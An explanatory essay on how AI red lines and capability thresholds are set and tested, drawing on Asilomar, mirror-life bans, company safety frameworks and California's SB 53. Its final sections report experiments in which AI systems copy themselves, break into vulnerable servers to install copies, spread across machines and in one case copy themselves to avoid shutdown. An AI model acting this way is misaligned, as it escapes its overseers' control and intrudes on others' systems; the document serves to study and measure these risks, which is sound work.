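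It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, provided the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels, each of which adds to the precautions of the one before:

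| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight, as with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new combination that shouldn't make the organism noticeably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
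| Moderate | A real chance of making something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The scientists at Asilomar judged some experiments too dangerous for even the highest level of containment. They deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. The ban applied only until better containment became available. In the terms used for AI, most of the Asilomar rules were capability thresholds and none was an absolute red line.

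The safety margin came from combining biological and physical barriers. Under guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, the riskier experiments had to use weakened *E. coli*, of which only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Walls and filters still mattered because a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, some 10,000 might survive.

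Most of the scientists who made these rules wanted to do the experiments themselves. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a rushed last morning. The organisers had stayed up the night before writing a statement, and the chairman called the final vote after the first lunch bell. Only four or five people opposed the statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the moratorium lifted without such strict categories. An open letter from the group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public should take part. The day after the vote, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

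The hazard estimates turned out to be much too high. A 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years, many of them inconceivable in 1975, with no documented hazard to public health. Most of those experiments took place after the rules were relaxed, so strict containment can't explain the safety record.

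But the scientists at Asilomar couldn't have known this. Fredrickson points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the experiments they had banned as potentially hazardous. So they called their levels provisional and asked for regular reassessment, which made their wrong guesses easy to correct.

### Stopping short of mirror bacteria

The proposed rule for mirror life is stricter. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its internal processes would work the same way, and it could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

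*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against making mirror bacteria. Katarzyna Adamala, who had worked towards a mirror cell before giving it up, wrote it with 37 other scientists. The main worry is that immune systems might respond poorly to mirror bacteria, because they recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. The sensors that first detect microbes might miss mirror ones. The body also cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces to the cells that organise a longer-term defence, but its enzymes can hardly cut mirror proteins. Some defences would probably still work, though perhaps not well enough to stop an infection. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria.

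The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That would make them a candidate for Bostrom's black ball. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones engineered not to survive outside a laboratory, without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Only such evidence could lift this ban, whatever the safeguards, so it is a red line in the strict sense.

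The margin in this case is time, because the group thought that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They wanted no research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to declare that they would not pay for it. They also suggested controls on some of the enabling technologies, so that anyone who tried to make the bacteria would still face several difficult steps. They didn't want to restrict all mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

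The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, both for drugs and for building a mirror cell. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, in China, reported making the long RNA molecules that a mirror ribosome needs, but not its dozens of proteins. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where to stop. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, which did not settle whether mirror ribosomes should be made.

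Nobody knows yet whether the warning was right. But researchers can partly test it without crossing the line, by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

### What carries over to AI

The properties of nitrogen nuclei haven't changed since 1942, so the Oak Ridge measurements apply to every bomb anyone will ever build. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do, so developers can't calculate a safety factor and must test each model instead. They can still copy the habit of assuming the worst where evidence is lacking, as some already do when they can't rule out a dangerous ability.

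Asilomar's sliding scale carries over to AI more directly, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Geneticists also relaxed their rules as they gained experience, which is harder to do with AI. They could study the same strain of *E. coli* for years, but a safe year with one AI model is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

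The NIH also funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money and compete with one another, so a company that stops may lose customers to the others. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work as well for controversies that involve economic self-interest.

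Competition also makes it harder to stop early. Few people lose anything yet if nobody builds a mirror cell, but AI companies sell the very abilities that lead towards the danger, such as writing software and doing research.

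## Working back from a catastrophe to a threshold

People can work out in advance which abilities would make an AI model too dangerous by starting with the disaster and reasoning backwards, even if they can't predict which models will have those abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe three steps. First, a company or regulator sets a risk threshold by defining a harm and the highest acceptable probability of it. Next, it builds a risk model, often called a threat model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Then it identifies the abilities that would push the risk over the limit and makes those its capability thresholds. When the danger is misuse, this usually means finding the step where would-be attackers are now most likely to fail, and working out what ability would get them past it.

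### Defining the harm

California enacted a definition with figures in September 2025, as part of Senate Bill 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers three kinds of incident:

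- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

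OpenAI works with two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with laws such as California's, sets theterms at 50 deaths and $1 billion, though it doesn't mention injuries. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, sets a much higher bar. Under that policy, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 60 people would therefore count as a catastrophe in California but fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's own policy. Both thresholds are far below Bostrom's "devastation", which starts at over a billion deaths.

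Other companies have chosen differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Meta described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams.

The choice of definition affects where the threshold falls, because small disasters are easier to cause than large ones. A model could be able to help someone kill 50 people long before it could help anyone kill thousands. All of these definitions also specify how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. California's law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't give a number.

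### Choosing a tolerable probability

Some other industries specify how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. British nuclear regulators use two limits. They consider a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries with two limits often require companies whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

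Nobody can simply copy these figures for AI, because each one has a unit and a scope, and a unit such as flight-hours doesn't apply to AI models. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an annual limit would fit the business cycle, but point out that making a biological weapon could take several years, so a one-year limit might miss it.

The scope of a limit matters too. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. For AI, someone would have to decide whether a limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each took a risk of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

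Regulators have mainly set the acceptable probabilities of accidents by looking at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied, yet the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the industry.

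Few regulators have tried a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but those in shipping have. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as scientific advances, might not show up in any company's revenue.

### From a chain of steps to an ability

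Meta's policy, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, works backwards from a catastrophe without using probabilities. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows the best security practices. In Meta's scenario, an AI system gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains wider access and steals the data or holds it to ransom. Meta then names an ability that could make this possible, which is completing complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

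Deriving a numerical threshold requires a probability for each step. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that twenty groups a year try to start an epidemic with a biological weapon. Half of them choose a suitable agent, 1 in 10 of those obtain it, 1 in 500 of those grow enough of it, 1 in 50 of those turn it into a usable weapon, and half of those release it effectively. Then:

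chance per attempt = 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1 in 1,000,000

risk per year = 20 × 1 in 1,000,000 = 2 in 100,000

If society tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year (10 in 100,000), the risk can grow fivefold before it reaches that limit, so the threshold is a fivefold uplift.

The hardest step in this example is growing the agent. A model that raised the chance of success at that step from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 would bring the yearly risk to the limit, even if it helped with nothing else. Perfect help with choosing and releasing the agent would only double the chance of success at each of those steps, raising the yearly risk to 8 in 100,000, which is still under the limit. A company could therefore base its capability threshold mainly on how much a model helps with growing the agent.

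But a model that made success 40% more likely at each of the five steps would also cross the line, because 1.4⁵ is about 5.4. A company that only tested for a big improvement at the hardest step would miss this. The case is realistic because *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that abilities tend to improve together, while most current risk models treat the steps as independent. AI could also encourage more groups to try, and if twice as many did, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough to cross the line.

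The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows how it changes if the number of attempts is ten times lower or higher and everything else stays the same. A tenfold error in the chance of success would have the same effect.

| Attempts per year (invented) | Risk per year without AI | Uplift at which total risk reaches 1 in 10,000 | Uplift at which AI adds 1 in 10,000 |
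|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 50-fold | 51-fold |
| 20 | 2 in 100,000 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 200 | 2 in 10,000 | Already over the limit | 1.5-fold |

With 200 attempts a year, the risk exceeds the limit even without AI, so a limit on total risk would forbid even a harmless model. The last column avoids this by counting only the risk AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach where AI worsens an existing danger.

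Measuring added risk also raises the problem of what to compare a model with. If a company compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, its own may add very little risk, and so may each of theirs. Every company could then be reckless partly because it expected the others to be. California's law partly closes this loophole. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

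### What experts want from thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts how thresholds for AI should work. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of these 379 people took part. They rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start of the survey to about 113 at the end. A separate public consultation with open-ended questions drew 45 participants.

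The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also wanted thresholds that authorities can enforce (1.46). They most firmly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They favoured separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

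The experts' opinions varied most on whether to define any thresholds by the computation used in training. They were almost as divided over whether a capability threshold should determine if a company pauses development. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

Participants were also divided on the method of working backwards. Those from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (0.70), while those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

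The experts supported red lines about as much as capability thresholds, but were readier to halt development over a red line:

| Statement | Capability thresholds | Red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Some thresholds should take this form | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| They should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| They should determine whether to withdraw or shut down a system already in use | 0.71 | 1.07 |
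| A company that exceeds one should notify an independent public body | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| A company that exceeds one should pause until it no longer does | 0.83, if it can't put adequate safeguards in place | 1.27 |

They also wanted different red lines for different abilities (0.97). In the public consultation, three people named self-replication as a red line.

Some of the support for halting probably comes from the survey's definition of a red line, which does not allow for safeguards, so anyone who accepted it would likely favour stopping. The wording of the statements probably mattered too. Two statements proposed nearly the same pause, but support was 0.93 for the one about the role of red lines and 1.27 for the one about a company that had crossed a red line.

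Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and some participants doubted that they are. The results are therefore better evidence about how experts would design red lines than about whether they want them.

### Estimates that nobody can check

When asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block an AI system's release, the experts gave an average response of 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. Twenty-two specialists discussed the same problem at the workshop that led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the estimate.

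Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve it. Every extra step needs another number, and each number may depend on the others. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Where the data are poor, an elaborate model can seem more accurate than it is.

Experts could supply the missing numbers, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers therefore ask language models to act as experts. This is circular, because the estimates come from the same type of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. A more capable model might also infer how its answers would be used and bias them.

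Risk models also usually cover only a few of a great many scenarios, so several participants thought that current methods mostly produce lower bounds. If so, an estimate above the limit gives a company good reason to act, provided its inputs are roughly right, but an estimate below the limit doesn't show that the total risk is below it. For example, if a company studies three ways its model might cause a catastrophe and their combined risk is under the limit, a fourth could still push the total over.

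The workshop participants suggested building several risk models on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Two models might produce very different estimates of the yearly damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. Researchers can also check one link at a time, for instance by running an uplift study and comparing the result with the number in the risk model.

### Limits that companies write for themselves

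The other main criticism is that the companies set their own limits. Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company stated a tolerable risk as both a probability and a severity, or described a process for deciding what was tolerable. OpenAI and xAI quantified the harm but didn't say what chance of it they would accept.

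A company can also change a limit it finds inconvenient. An early draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The next month xAI published the final policy without those thresholds. Outsiders had no way to tell whether xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

Competition can also loosen limits. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk.

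The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also graded published policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. Some of the policies have changed since then. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 governance framework that it now estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the part on which risks it will accept still gives no acceptable probability.

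California's law doesn't fill this gap. It requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer sets its own thresholds, which is close to the arrangement that Schuett's experts liked least. The law may even reward vagueness, because it is hard to prove a violation when the limit is imprecise.

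Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerable risk, because regulators have the most legitimacy to decide what risks the public should accept. Companies would then work out which abilities exceed that level. Because companies would have a reason to produce low estimates, regulators would have to check the calculations or make their own. One safeguard would be to give each step in the chain to a different assessor. In the invented example, different people would estimate the chance of growing the agent and the chance of releasing it, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the total.

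### Why companies test abilities instead

Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend that companies define a tolerable risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. This is more practical because testers can observe whether a model gives a novice correct instructions, but not whether the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. Governments know more than companies about both, but less about the companies' models.

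This doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that sets its threshold at a fivefold uplift has still guessed the number of attackers, and the threshold alone doesn't reveal that guess. But the company has made the guess before it has a finished model to sell, and if it publishes its reasoning, others can challenge it. The company will then find it harder to argue that whatever risk the new model poses is acceptable.

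Setting thresholds without considering risk would be worse. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to a catastrophe, and gave little attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. Companies could also tolerate far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because they have set each threshold separately and never compared them in the same units.

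Working backwards from a catastrophe is more reliable for choosing which abilities to test than for deciding how much of an ability is too much. In the invented example, a tenfold change in the number of attempts either raised the threshold from a fivefold uplift to a fiftyfold one or meant the world was already over the limit. Growing the agent remained the hardest step in every case.

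## Testing a model against a line

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. Google and OpenAI had recently tested more capable models for the same ability and reported the lowest level of risk. The tests differed in what they measured and how. To determine whether a model has crossed a line, testers have to decide what to measure, how hard to push the model, when to test it, and what result would rule the ability out.

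### What to measure

Training compute is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet the Act's duties on serious risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither rule banned any model, and nobody has shown that danger starts at either number.

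The link between compute and ability also drifts as training methods improve, as Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out. The models in the Fudan experiment show how much a compute threshold can miss. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token (a fragment of text the model learns from). One of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, has about 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

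6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, the other model, comes out at about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Neither rule would have flagged the two models that the Fudan researchers placed over a red line.

Compute has an advantage over every direct test because a developer knows the figure before training starts, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Toh and Jain would treat it as a floor, so a large figure is a reason for caution but a small one doesn't show that a model is safe.

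| Measure | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations | Better training methods, and tools that users add later |
| Benchmark score | Set the model fixed questions or tasks and mark them automatically | Whether the skill carries over to real work, or the model had already seen the answers in training |
| Expert trial | Have specialists probe the model and judge its work | What a novice could do with the same model |
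| Human uplift study | Randomly give some people the model and others not, then compare them | Newer models, which may be out before the study is finished |

The right measure depends on the danger. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without a model, suits misuse, where a person does the harm and the model helps. Anthropic has run one with its model Claude on a harmless task, working on robot dogs. A system copying itself may involve no person to help, so testers use agent tasks for that danger, in which the model has a computer and a goal and works alone.

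### How hard to push, and when

A test result depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and break a job into steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built, using a standard set of programming problems. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. A developer that tests a model only in a minimal scaffold could therefore underestimate its abilities by a generation.

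Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-122B, refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9, which is 7% of all runs and 19% of those it attempted. The higher figure is the better measure of capability, particularly for a model whose weights anyone can download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large open model for less than $200.

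Developers used to test mainly before release, but a company may use a model internally for weeks before the public sees it. OpenAI now makes models like GPT-6 Astra pass an alignment test before its own staff can use them. Tests also go out of date after release, when users connect the model to new tools. Google DeepMind's original *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for a new round of tests each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

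### What it takes to rule an ability out

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed. In Palisade's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 tried 47 times and never produced a working copy. If its true success rate were 6%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing 47 times in a row, so the test rules out only rates above roughly 6%, at 95% confidence. Ten failures in ten attempts would rule out only rates above 26%. A real system could keep trying, and at 6% per attempt it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

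Testers can make a stronger case that a model lacks a dangerous ability by splitting the activity into steps. If the model can't do a required step, even after testers have tried hard to bring the ability out, it can't do the whole activity. But a model that can do each step may still fail at the whole activity. If it manages each of five steps 80% of the time, independently, it will complete all five only 33% of the time. Tests of separate steps are therefore much better for ruling an ability out than for showing that a model has it.

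Testers have to be right about which steps are necessary to cross a line. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the model's weights from the machine it was already on. But in some runs it worked out that the same weights were on a public website and downloaded them from there, though nobody had suggested it. A test that treated copying the weights from the original machine as an essential step would have missed this route.

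### Why a warning line sits lower

The right gap between a warning line and the threshold above it depends on how fast AI improves, how often the developer tests and how long the developer takes to respond.

Suppose that the ability of a developer's best model doubles every 100 days, that tests come every 90 days, and that new safeguards take 60 days to put in place. These numbers are invented. In the worst case, a model scores just under the warning line on the day of a test. Nobody finds out that it has passed the line until the next test, 90 days later, and the safeguards are ready 60 days after that. In those 150 days, ability grows by a factor of:

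2^(150/100) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

If the threshold is completing a project that would take a human expert 40 hours, the warning line should be at about 14 hours. If the tests might bring out only half of what the model can do, the margin has to double to a factor of about 5.7, which puts the warning line at 7 hours.

Google DeepMind's later frameworks use the same reasoning. They set "alert thresholds", which are test results that mean a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It had not reached the critical level, but the company thought a new version might within a few months.

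In its framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and monitor it. Between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model, and above the red line it must suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line is partly a capability threshold because crossing it already requires action, whereas a Google alert mainly starts preparations. When the laboratory tested models for self-replication in 2025, most were below the yellow line, a few reasoning models were above it, and none had crossed the red line.

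The weak point in the calculation is the doubling time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The next two models AISI reported on were well above even that trend. A developer that used the 8-month figure, with the same 90 and 60 days, would have chosen a margin of about 1.5. If the true doubling time were 4.7 months, a model just under its warning line would reach the threshold after 88 days, two days before the next test.

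Ability can also jump from one model to the next. On Palisade's task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 16% of the runs it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. A formula that assumes smooth growth can't predict such a jump, so testing every new model before anyone uses it is safer than testing on a fixed schedule. A larger margin also helps, but models will cross a warning line set at a sixth of the threshold long before there is any danger, and people may learn to ignore the warning.

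### Whether an alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that people will never get an obvious signal that it is time to act. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

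Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. People often know there may be a fire, but each waits for the others to move. He argues that nothing will play this role for AI, because experts can explain away every sign and because a breakthrough can look distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later.

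Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, makes a version of this argument for red lines. There may be no sudden change between today's models and superintelligence, and no large accident to warn people, so they could pass the point of no return without realising it. Segerie therefore argues for drawing red lines early, since they are one of the few ways to stop people from gradually getting used to the danger.

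This suggests, in reply to Yudkowsky, that people can build the alarm themselves. If governments and companies agree in advance that a certain test result means stop, nobody has to risk looking foolish by acting first. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts also argued in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups can escape this kind of paralysis without one unmistakable signal. Some alarms have sounded. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack.

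The reply works only if people accept the test. In the smoke experiment, all the students could see the smoke. With AI, one group can publish a result it regards as proof that a line has been crossed, while other experts see the same experiment as an ordinary computing task. This is roughly what happened after the Fudan announcement.

### Self-replication: one line, several tests

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B a scaffold that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate copy that worked the same way and could keep running without the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. Some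 runs took more than 30 steps. In one failed run, the system shut down its own model after identifying it as a possible obstacle to the copy.

The researchers said they had mostly followed the methods of OpenAI and Google, with a scaffold that made the model plan three steps ahead and divide its reasoning into smaller parts. They chose weaker models because the weights were available. A copy of a system that runs on OpenAI's servers isn't independent, since OpenAI can switch off both.

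*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, of which 11 succeeded at least once. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers thought companies had missed the ability partly because they tested separate skills rather than the whole task. They also complained that the companies had published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to repeat the tests.

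But the task was easy for the Fudan systems. The files were in the folder where each system started, the hardware was powerful enough to run a second copy, and nobody tried to stop them. System administrators routinely copy folders and start programs. In the follow-up, the copy had to run on a separate device, but the system already had access to it. In one case a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown, though in the 2024 version the researchers had added code that instructed it to do so.

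UK AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests the parts that Fudan left out. Its 20 groups of tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud provider, obtaining a model's weights and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half of the tasks in 15 of the groups, if one success in ten attempts counts as solving a task. On a subset of 11 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to do everything in sequence without anyone noticing.

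Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged the 2025 Fudan paper to be weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench to be weak evidence that they can't, so they rated the ability "speculative". The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because Fudan tested a whole task under easy conditions, while RepliBench tested harder parts one at a time. A model could do well on the first and badly on some of the second. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025.

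Palisade's experiments in 2026 combined the whole task with a break-in. The change over less than a year was large:

| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These four models can't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Strictly speaking, this is replication but not self-replication. Several Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine without human involvement after the first instruction.

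Palisade's servers were still far easier targets than most real ones. Each had a known weakness and no active defences, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly also thought a company would notice 100 gigabytes of data moving through its network each time the system broke into a new machine. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate.

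Air and colleagues accept most of this and suspect that finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle. They are less sure that the data transfers would expose a system, because large transfers are normal wherever people run AI models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and companies typically need 10 days to detect an intrusion.

The newest results bear on the objection about size. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps,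 according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The copies might take days to double in number, but switching off one data centre would not stop them.

Whether AI has crossed this line depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing statement forbids even the ability of an AI system to copy itself without permission. A system that needs no help when someone tells it to copy itself could presumably do the same without permission, so on this wording AI probably crossed the line in 2024. If the line is the ability to break into a poorly defended machine and set up a working copy there, models had crossed it in the laboratory by spring 2026. But no test has shown a system spreading across the internet while people try to remove it.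 Such spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone deletes it, which none of these experiments measured.

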